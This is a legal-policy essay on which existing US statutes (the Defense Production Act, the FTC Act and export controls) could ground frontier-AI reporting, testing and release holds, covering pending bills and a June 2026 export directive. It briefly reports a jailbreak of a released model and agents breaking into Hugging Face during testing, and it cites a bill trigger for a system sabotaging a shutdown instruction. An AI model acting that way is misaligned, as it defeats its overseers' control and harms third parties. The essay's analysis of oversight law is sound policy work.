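# Overseeing frontier AI through several existing US statutes: legal authority and judicial review

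## The duties in question and why their legal source matters

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A small number of US companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires them to tell the government how much computing power they use or to submit a model for testing. Their leaders signed an accord with President Trump in September, but it is voluntary and relies on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety laws, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

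The executive branch has powers over defence production, exports, foreign transactions, government contracts and energy, most of which Congress granted long before frontier AI models existed. Officials who want to oversee frontier AI without waiting for a new law would have to rely on these powers. The result would be a composite scheme, a set of duties that serve one policy but each rest on a different statute.

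### The bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would supply much of the missing mandate. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Developers would report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce, and the very largest would have to hire a government-licensed private auditor. Civil penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

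The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to keep the technical means to shut such a system down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists triggers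 that include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction and unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The emergency power would therefore apply after something has gone wrong, when the system is already offered to outsiders. In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would cover a case like this, because the breach began in OpenAI's internal testing with a model it had not released.

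*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two stronger proposals from the first days of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before deployment, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment, so if a version were signed in spring 2027, they would not apply until autumn 2028.

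None of these proposals is close to becoming law. AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill, and any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. But Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance, so the gap in the law could last for years.

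### Four duties

"Oversight" covers demands of very different weight, and a statute that supports one may give no support to another. Four duties matter here:

1. Compute reporting. The developer tells the government what computing clusters it owns and how much computing power it used to train a model.
2. Test reporting. The developer hands over the results of its own tests for dangerous capabilities.
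3. Government access. The developer lets officials, or testers whom they choose, examine the model themselves.
4. Release hold. The developer may not release the model until the government clears it.

Test reporting and government access are both forms of a model testing requirement. They are worth separating because they ask for different things.

Compute reporting requires only facts that the developer already has, since it knows how many chips it runs and for how long. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and would pass the FRONTIER Act's threshold in about 29 days. Filling in the form takes little work and does not change how the company trains or sells its model. A statutory power to collect this kind of information is therefore enough to support the duty.

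Requiring a developer to report tests it has already run is nearly the same as imposing other reporting duties. But a company that runs no tests has nothing to report, so to get useful results the government must also specify which tests to run and when. It would then be directing research as well as asking for records, and a power to obtain information does not obviously include a power to order someone to create it.

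A duty to give the government access requires a company to open up the product itself. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, cite an example of outside testing in which the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos model could manage a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take a person 20 hours. Officials need to use the model to learn that, perhaps with its safeguards off, because a questionnaire would not reveal it. Some tests may also require the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, which a rival or thief could copy. A statute that supports such a duty has to authorise something close to an inspection of private property, and the company will want to know how its secrets will be protected afterwards.

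A release hold goes further because it reverses the usual rule that a company may sell a lawful product unless the government shows a reason to stop it. The company must instead wait, at its own expense, for an official's permission. This is a licensing requirement, which normally needs a statute that prohibits unlicensed activity, names who decides, and sets a standard for refusing. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, companies already wait for clearance that no statute requires.

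The four duties are ordered by how far each intrudes on the developer, but a less intrusive duty is not always easier to impose under existing law. Export law, for instance, contains a full licensing power, so the government may find it easier to hold back a transfer to foreign users than to demand test results for a model used only in the United States. The administration used export law in a June 2026 directive, the same month it issued an executive order on voluntary testing.

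### How a statute becomes a duty

American agencies have only the regulatory powers that Congress delegates to them. A lawyer reading a delegation will ask who holds the power, what conditions must be met before using it, what it allows, and for what purpose.

For example, the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the President direct and question industry for national defence. Section 705 authorises him to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as he finds necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. The President has delegated that power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and industrial surveys. BIS has used the power mostly to survey defence-relevant industries, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law and AI. A developer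 asked under section 705 how its chatbot behaves under attack can therefore accept that Commerce may demand information, but dispute that this demand helps to administer a law on defence production.

An executive order is a President's written direction to the executive branch. It can set priorities, tell agencies to use powers they already hold, and delegate powers that a statute gives to the President. It can bind a private company only where Congress (or, more rarely, the Constitution) has given the President power over that company's conduct. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it.

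Executive orders are also easy to undo. In Executive Order 14110 of 2023, President Biden told Commerce to require developers to report on training, the security of model weights and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Commerce had begun to demand those reports by late January 2024, but President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

An agency that wants to bind a whole industry usually makes a rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, the agency must publish a proposal that names the statute it relies on, let anyone comment, and answer the significant comments when it issues the final rule. The rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. This process, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, often takes a year or more from proposal to final rule. Exceptions include military or foreign affairs, government contracts, and cases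 in which the agency shows good cause to avoid the delay. An agency in a hurry therefore has reason to look for a statute that fits one of these exceptions.

A company that objects to a final rule or order can sue under the APA. The court can set the agency's action aside if the agency exceeded its authority under the statute, failed to follow the required procedure, violated the Constitution, or acted "arbitrarily", which in practice means that it failed to consider the important evidence or give a reasoned explanation. Judges now decide for themselves how far the statute reaches, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress may still expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion.

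Even review under the APA depends on which law creates the duty. The APA does not apply to the President's own acts, so challengers generally sue the agency that carries them out. Congress has also exempted actions under the main export control statute from the APA's rulemaking and review provisions. The same request for test results might therefore require a year of public comment under one statute but only a letter under another. The penalties for refusal and the chances in court might also differ. Before relying on the older statutes, the government has to show that they cover AI at all, whereas a FRONTIER Act would address AI directly.

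### Two readings of the existing powers

The Institute for Law and AI asked how much oversight the government could achieve without new legislation. It thought that a comprehensive regime to track and license AI hardware, the creation of frontier models and their dissemination would almost certainly require a new statute. But it judged several existing powers particularly promising as partial substitutes: the DPA, the Export Administration Regulations, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers.

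The institute deliberately included a wide range of powers, some of which would probably draw serious legal challenges if used. It estimated how likely the government was to use each power but declined to estimate how likely that use was to survive in court, since too much would depend on the details. A power ranked as "promising" is therefore relevant and usable, but may still be open to legal challenge.

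Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, and Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, address a narrower question. They wrote in May 2026, after press reports that the administration was considering a review system that would give the government "first access" to new models, and they conclude that the President lacks the authority to mandate such a system. They dismiss IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934 in two sentences, saying that courts would probably reject such stretched readings. They discuss the DPA at more length. Title I covers priority for defence contracts, Title III covers production incentives, and Title VII, which contains section 705, is what they call a "potpourri" of supporting provisions. They accept that the government may use the DPA to inspect a firm's books and records for weak points in supply chains, but they argue that handing over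 a model does not fit neatly under any of these provisions.

The alternative proposal is voluntary. Developers would give a new model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models by agreement with developers, two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, the federal cybersecurity agency could help likely victims prepare. The proposal's proponents admit that its weak point is its reliance on companies' consent. They expect companies to agree because a mandatory regime or public blame for an attack would look worse. A company that doubts either prospect has less reason to delay release.

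The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Ball and Frazier argue about government access and, by implication, a release hold. They say little that would defeat plain compute reporting, and they do not examine export controls or contract conditions as grounds for a mandate. The institute never claimed that existing law supports a full licensing regime. The two sides disagree mainly about section 705. The institute considered the public arguments against Biden's use of the DPA legally dubious, though it conceded that open-ended reporting in peacetime was unusual for a power used mostly for one-off surveys. Ball and Frazier would keep the section close to that older use.

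Both works analyze each statute separately, so they don't address what happens when the government relies on several at once. In that case, the government could be making either of two claims.

One possible arrangement gives each duty its own statute. For example, the Defense Production Act could support compute reporting, while government access could be a term of federal contracts. A court could then judge each duty separately, upholding some and striking down others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four duties each have a 70 per cent chance of surviving and that the cases are independent. The chance that at least one survives is over 99 per cent, but the chance that all four do is 0.7^4, or about 24 per cent. Real cases would not be independent, since a judge who reads one national security statute narrowly may well read the next one the same way.

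The other claim is that several weak statutes add up to one strong power. The government might use it to justify holding the release of a model that its developer offers only to private customers in the United States. It might concede that the DPA only lets it ask questions, that export law only governs what goes abroad and that contract terms only bind its suppliers, but argue that Congress, having granted all three powers, must have meant the executive to control dangerous technology generally. This is much harder to argue, because each statute's limits are as binding as its powers, and Congress may have chosen not to grant a power that none of the three provides.

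## Compelled reports under the Defense Production Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act

Compute and test reporting requirements make a developer provide information but do not require changes to its product. Two statutes, the DPA and the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, let the federal government demand information from a company that has no government contract and exports nothing. The DPA grants this power in section 705. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the competition and consumer protection agency, order companies to file reports. The Biden administration relied on section 705 for its AI reporting requirements and proposed a rule but did not finalize it.

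### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act applies to "any person", so the government can question a company even if it makes nothing the military buys. *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, in the U.S. Code, allows the President, acting through the Commerce Department, to require reports, make a company keep records, take sworn testimony, and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property".

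The demand must serve the administration of the DPA, and the President judges "in his discretion" whether it does. In 2003 Congress added a sentence under which this power "includes" gathering information for studies of how well US industry can support the national defence. Because of the word "includes", the power is not limited to such studies.

Before an inquiry begins, a competent authority must define its scope and purpose, and the government must make sure that no "Federal or other responsible agency" already holds adequate data. A developer that gives its test results to CAISI by agreement, or files reports under California's law, could object that Commerce should check those sources first. The objection would probably shorten the questionnaire but not block it, since an agreement with one company gives Commerce no data about the others.

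Congress exempted DPA regulations from the APA's rulemaking provisions but still requires at least 30 days for public comment, which an agency can skip for a temporary rule in urgent circumstances. Once the general regulations on scope and purpose are in place, an agency can issue a subpoena or survey named companies without making another rule.

If a company defies a subpoena, a federal district court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. The government can also seek an injunction under section 706. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer (the FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million per violation per day), so most of the pressure to comply has to come from the prison term and the court order.

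A company can ask for confidential treatment of the information it provides. Officials may then disclose it only if the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully leaks it faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer. These protections are adequate for a description of a training run, but they would reassure a developer much less if the government asked for the model's weights, because a criminal penalty for leaks does not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into a government computer.

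Title I of the DPA is a different kind of power because it lets the President direct what companies do, including requiring them to accept federal contracts and put that work ahead of other customers'. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* recounts that the government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to get masks and ventilators on its own timetable. In theory, the government could place a priority order for access to a frontier model and then test the model, which would come closer to giving it government access than section 705 does on most readings.

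Title I also covers the allocation of materials, services and facilities. The same memorandum describes how the government could use this power to create a partial licensing system, by allocating scarce AI chips only to companies that met its conditions. It describes the idea as unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, because no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Controlling the civilian market for a material also requires a finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption. Section 705 has no scarcity condition, so an administration could much more easily use the Act to get information about AI developers than to steer them.

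### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The last long extension ended on 30 September 2025, and the Act lapsed until November. During the lapse, agencies could not award new priority-rated contracts, but they could arguably still place rated orders under existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

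Congress has since extended the Act three times, for a few months each time:

- In November 2025 it moved the expiry date to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).
- In December 2025 the annual defence authorisation act moved it to 30 September 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records.
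- In September 2026 a stopgap spending law moved it to 11 December 2026.

The text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) replaces the September date with the December one and changes nothing else in the DPA. The House took up the package containing these extensions on 1 September, according to the Congressional Record (2026), and President Trump signed it the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that he then used the Act on 22 October to support oil production. So the Act is in force in early December 2026, but it expires within days. Congress was expecting to write another stopgap by the 11th, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, and the DPA will lapse again unless that law or another one extends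 it.

The effect of a lapse on section 705 is unclear. The power lasts under that section while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but Congress exempted only four sections of the Act from expiry, and section 705 is not among them. A company that received a demand during a lapse could argue that the power had expired with the rest of the Act. Commerce would reply that this reading makes the two-year extension pointless. That argument seems stronger to me, but Commerce would still have to explain which part of a largely expired Act it was administering. Section 706 at least preserves prosecutions for violations committed before the lapse.

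A quarterly reporting duty is hard to run under a statute that Congress renews for ten weeks at a time, but a longer renewal is pending. In April the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 to send the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) to the full House. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would extend the DPA to September 2031, raise the maximum fine for refusing information to $100,000, and bar the President from using the information power to obtain sensitive personal data. It would also limit Title I's priority power to declared emergencies and create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI, within the committee that coordinates use of the DPA. In August the bill had no Senate companion, and it too will lapse on 3 January if Congress has not passed it.

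### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, is the one full attempt to base AI reporting requirements on the DPA. It covered companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security. It also covered anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster. Model developers were to report on training, weights and red-teaming "on an ongoing basis". Biden cited the DPA without naming a section, but the Institute for Law and AI inferred from the order's wording and later statements by the Commerce Department that he meant section 705.

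Commerce made its first demands in early 2024 without a public rule. In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent one, with two triggers:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, whose machines exchange data at more than 300 gigabits a second.

A company would tell BIS every quarter whether it had crossed either threshold or planned to within six months. BIS would then send it questions to answer within 30 days. The questions would cover training activities and their security, who held the weights and how they protected them, red-team results, and other matters bearing on safety or national security. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies would have to report and that the work would take about 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or a little over eight weeks of one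 employee's time.

A cluster at the cluster threshold could complete a run at the training threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Clusters never run at their theoretical peak, but 40 per cent of that peak is a reasonable figure for a large training run, and at that rate the cluster would sustain 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

A cluster half that size would fall below the second threshold, but it would reach 10^26 operations in 58 days and so meet the first, the training threshold. The larger cluster could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in a 90-day quarter, enough for three runs at the training threshold. A developer that reported only on the past quarter could therefore finish training a model, and perhaps release it, before BIS knew the run had begun. The six-month look-ahead addressed this, provided that companies planned that far ahead and reported their plans honestly.

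BIS took comments until 11 October 2024 and never issued a final rule. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his own AI policy. No company had sued by the time the institute wrote its memorandum, and the revocation left nothing to challenge. No court has tested the legal theory behind the order, and because Section 705 did not change, a later President could rely on that theory again.

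### An industry study or regulation

Mehra (2025) makes the fullest argument against the order in *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center policy brief. She concedes that Section 705 gives the President wide discretion, but argues that it applies only to administering the DPA, which exists to ensure that the country has the goods and services its defence requires. AI was not in short supply, she argues, and nothing in the order would have produced more of it. She thinks the reporting duties would, if anything, have slowed its development, and that the information looked more useful for designing future regulation than for decisions about defence production.

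BIS's habit of running one-off surveys supports her, and the institute found that the bureau had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. When Congress renewed the DPA in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that collecting such data from companies in peacetime would intrude on their owners and workers. His remark does not bind a court, but it shows that even the official who held the power thought a peacetime survey was near the limit of that power. In a typical recent study, announced in November 2026, the Pentagon and BIS will survey about 500 manufacturing entities on what holds back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in the defence industry, according to a Pentagon release carried by Newsroom America. If the answer is that qualifying a part takes too long, the Pentagon can change how it qualifies parts. A finding that a chatbot gives useful advice on making a pathogen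 would less obviously lead to a production decision.

The government has a respectable answer, starting with the Act's definition of national defence. The definition once covered military and atomic energy programmes. It now also covers homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", and critical infrastructure includes "cyber" systems. BIS argued in its 2024 proposal that military suppliers would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and resistant to attack. In a survey of steelmakers, the government could surely ask how often their steel cracks. By the same reasoning, it could ask AI developers for red-team results, because red-teaming tests for defects such as whether an outsider can turn a model against its user's network.

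Repeating a study also does not make it unlawful. Section 705 lets the President "require such reports and the keeping of such records" as he needs, and does not limit him to one round. A survey of frontier AI is out of date within months, so it would need repeating more often than a survey of shipyards, which may stay accurate for years.

Some of the criticism was also misdirected. Mehra quotes the order's concerns about fraud, bias and displaced workers, but these come from its opening statements of policy, not from section 4.2, whose stated purpose was "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, does quote that line in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, and calls the result a "backdoor licensing regime". But the order had no approval step, and a company could release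 its model even after reporting terrible results. The group also doubted that AI-enabled hacking was feasible even with the most advanced models. That doubt was reasonable at the time but no longer is after the UK tests of Mythos and the July break-in at Hugging Face, both of which an administration could cite in a new order.

I expect the outcome to depend on how the government uses the reports. If officials use them to decide which models may be sold, a court will conclude that the government is using a power to gather information to run a regulatory scheme, which section 705 does not authorize. The reports need to support something that the DPA itself provides for. That could be investment in production under Title III, or a voluntary agreement under section 708, which lets the President sponsor agreements among competitors to help provide for the national defence and protects the participants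 from antitrust suits. The institute suggests that developers could use such an agreement to share findings on dangerous capabilities or settle common safety standards. Collecting test results to draft and supervise the agreement could plausibly count as administering the DPA. Section 708 is also one of the four sections that do not expire, so this justification would survive a lapse.

Mehra would require more. She accepts that a President could use the DPA on AI if the order had a concrete link to defence capabilities, addressed specific and identifiable threats, and imposed measures tied to tangible defence needs. She takes the first condition from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed an order under a different statute. She thinks courts would probably defer to an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to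 guard against foreign adversaries. Compute reporting could easily be drafted to meet her conditions, since the location and size of the country's computing capacity is the kind of information industrial surveys have always covered. Reports on cyber tests could probably meet them too, but reports on a model's tendency to discriminate, for example, could not.

### Reporting tests and running them

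Even on the generous reading, a developer may have no results to report. Biden's order dealt with this only indirectly: companies were to report the results of red-teaming that followed guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and, until that guidance existed, the results of any relevant red-teaming they had done. A company that had done none could say so. Lying would be a crime, and officials would know where to look next, but they would not learn whether the model was dangerous.

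Section 705 authorises Commerce to obtain information, require reports and records, inspect, and take testimony. The government's best argument that this includes ordering the tests is that every report involves some work. A company asked for its training compute has to multiply chips by hours and utilisation, and nobody would say that Commerce had exceeded its power by requiring that calculation. On this view, producing a test result differs only in taking more work.

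I don't think the argument holds. The compute figure describes something the company has already done. To find out whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, the company must design, staff and run an experiment, which produces information that did not exist before. When Congress wants manufacturers to test their products, it usually grants a separate power to require testing. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency requires chemical tests under section 4 and collects reports and records under section 8. If a reporting power already included testing, section 4 would be largely redundant.

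Mehra nonetheless lists, among lawful uses of the DPA, an order requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to withstand hostile uses such as cyberattacks on defence networks. This is odd in the leading critique of Biden's order, because the requirement would demand more than anything in section 4.2 of that order. She explains why such a requirement would serve the national defence, but that purpose alone does not authorise it, and she does not identify a provision that does.

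The government could also argue that the word "property" in section 705 lets it inspect a model, since the model belongs to its developer. Ball and Frazier's supply-chain reading of the inspection power would leave little room for that argument. Looking over a factory also differs in practice from spending weeks on a company's computers trying to make its model misbehave. The word is a much stronger basis for inspecting a data centre to confirm how many chips it holds, though the Fourth Amendment limits even that.

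### Special reports to the Federal Trade Commission

Under section 6(b), the FTC may order companies to file "annual or special" reports, or to answer specific questions in writing, about their organisation, business, conduct, practices and management. It need not show a connection to defence production or suspect anyone of breaking the law. The exemptions for banks and common carriers do not cover AI developers.

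The word "annual" in the FTC Act means that the FTC can require repeated reports, which remains an open question under the DPA. In the 1970s the agency required several hundred large manufacturers to file yearly reports that broke down their finances by line of business. The companies challenged the programme, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in 1978. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court had already upheld an FTC demand for special reports from salt producers and said that an agency may investigate merely to assure itself that the law is being obeyed.

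The FTC has also used this power on AI companies. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their investments and partnerships in generative AI, and its staff published a report a year later. In September 2025 it sent orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, asking among other things how they measured, tested and monitored harm to children. This amounts to test reporting, though for a consumer harm rather than a national security one. Both studies covered fewer than ten companies, the threshold at which the Paperwork Reduction Act requires clearance from the White House budget office. There are few enough frontier developers that a study of them would also stay below it.

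On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The confirmation leaves open whether the probe is a section 6(b) study or a law enforcement investigation. In a section 6(b) study, the FTC questions an industry to understand it and may publish what it learns. In a law enforcement investigation, it normally uses civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena for documents and testimony about suspected violations, and may sue. An investigation could compel more detail about a single incident, but it would not create a standing duty to report, because the demands stop when the case closes.

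If the FTC wanted regular reports on frontier models, it would have to connect them to its own work. That is easy when a developer tells customers its model has passed safety tests, a claim the FTC can check because a false one may be a deceptive practice. The size of a training run is harder to link to consumer protection, but it bears on competition because access to computing power helps determine who can enter the market. Biological weapons tests are furthest from the agency's work. Section 6(b) is broad enough to cover all of these, but a developer would object that the FTC was collecting security information for another department.

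Enforcement of section 6(b) orders is also weak. A company that ignores an order faces no penalties until 30 days after a notice of default. The statute set the penalty at $100 a day, and although that figure has been raised for inflation, it is still very small. The FTC's more effective remedy is to have the Attorney General ask a court to order compliance. Like section 705, section 6(b) lets the government ask what tests a company has run but does not clearly let it order new ones.

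Confidentiality rules also limit what agencies in a composite scheme can share with each other. The FTC may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and it may generally share such material with other federal agencies only for law enforcement, after they certify that they will keep it confidential. CAISI tests models but enforces no law, so the FTC could hold red-team results that CAISI needs to plan its own tests and have no straightforward way to pass them on.

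## Export controls on chips, model weights and access to models

Sections 705 and 6(b) let officials question a developer but not stop it from supplying its technology. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department forbid a company to send an item abroad without a licence, and attach conditions to that licence. Commerce first used this power against a frontier model in June 2026, and within hours Anthropic had switched off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide.

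### From item to licence

BIS applies ECRA through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods, software and technology. Nearly everything located or made in the United States is "subject to the EAR", unless its owner has published it or another agency controls it. But most items subject to the EAR can go to most countries without a licence.

The Commerce Control List gives each sensitive item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and determines for which destinations exports need a licence. An export may also need a licence because of who the buyer is or how the item will be used. Cremean (2025) notes in *AI Export Controls* that these end-user and end-use controls cover US-origin items even if they are not on the list.

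BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a specified export by sending it an is-informed letter. The letter takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish it or invite comment first. ECRA requires Commerce to maintain a process for such individual notices, so the instrument is lawful, though a particular use of it may not be. BIS sent Nvidia such letters about sales to China as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the letters normally concern particular counterparties and that a public restriction often follows.

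The exporter then applies to BIS, describing the item, the buyer and the use. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. Breaking a condition is an offence, as is exporting without a licence. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted upwards for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. A developer can easily ignore the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine, but a penalty of twice the value of its foreign sales would be much harder to ignore.

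Sharing technology with a foreign person inside the United States can count as an export. If a company in San Francisco shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the EAR treat this as an export to India, called a deemed export. The rule covers only a "release" of technology or source code. A release means letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology or code, or passing it on in speech or writing. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, wherever they were born.

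### Conditions on chips sent abroad

BIS can ask exporters for facts that it could not easily get with a questionnaire, because they need its approval for a licence. Since January 2026 it has considered some advanced chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, provided that exporters meet criteria on security, testing and production, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). For the testing, an independent laboratory must confirm the chip's performance, but it does not have to examine the behaviour of any AI model.

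BIS also approves some foreign sites in advance as "validated end users", which can then receive controlled items without a licence for each shipment. In 2024 it opened the programme to data centres. An operator seeking the status has to describe its security, customers and equipment, file reports, and let US officials inspect the site. BIS can revoke the status, as it did with three Chinese facilities at the end of 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier.

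These conditions can amount to large-scale compute reporting. In November 2025 Commerce approved sales of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second (an assumed round figure), 35,000 chips would perform 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in about 33 days. A report on who used such a site, and for how long, would show whether anyone had trained a frontier model there. The operator would also have to report on any American developer that rented the site.

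The same chips in a Texas data centre would produce no such report, because selling them there is not an export. A foreign engineer who runs programs on them does not learn how to make them, so there is no deemed export of the chip technology either. Without an export, there is no licence to which BIS can attach a condition. ECRA lets Commerce demand information and inspect records, but only to carry out ECRA, so the government would face a harder version of the dispute over the purpose of section 705. A developer can also avoid the conditions by moving a training run to the United States. The government's leverage also depends on keeping the underlying control in place, and Crowell & Moring's *The Month in International Trade* (2026) records that BIS eased its controls on the UAE on 10 July 2026.

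### The AI Diffusion Rule

Model weights are much easier to move than chips. In its last week, the Biden administration tried to control exports of weights through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), which BIS published on 15 January 2025. The rule created a new list entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send these weights to most of the world, with an exception for many recipients based in the United States or close allies. The control did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, or the training or use of closed models within the United States.

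On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind it, publish a formal notice later and not enforce it in the meantime. This is consistent with both Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which says the Trump administration rescinded the rule that month, and an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq (2026), which describes a policy of non-enforcement. An announcement alone cannot remove a rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) also describes ECCN 4E091 as "currently not enforced" in June 2026, so the control probably remained on the books without effect. In either case, Anthropic faced no enforced control on model weights when Commerce wrote to it in June 2026.

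### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic announced Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. According to HSF Kramer, Fable 5 was essentially Mythos with safeguards added so that the public could use it. A researcher at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Reddie recounts that Amazon's chief executive passed the warning to officials.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was, and Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said that the jailbreak made the model usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow technique that turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find.

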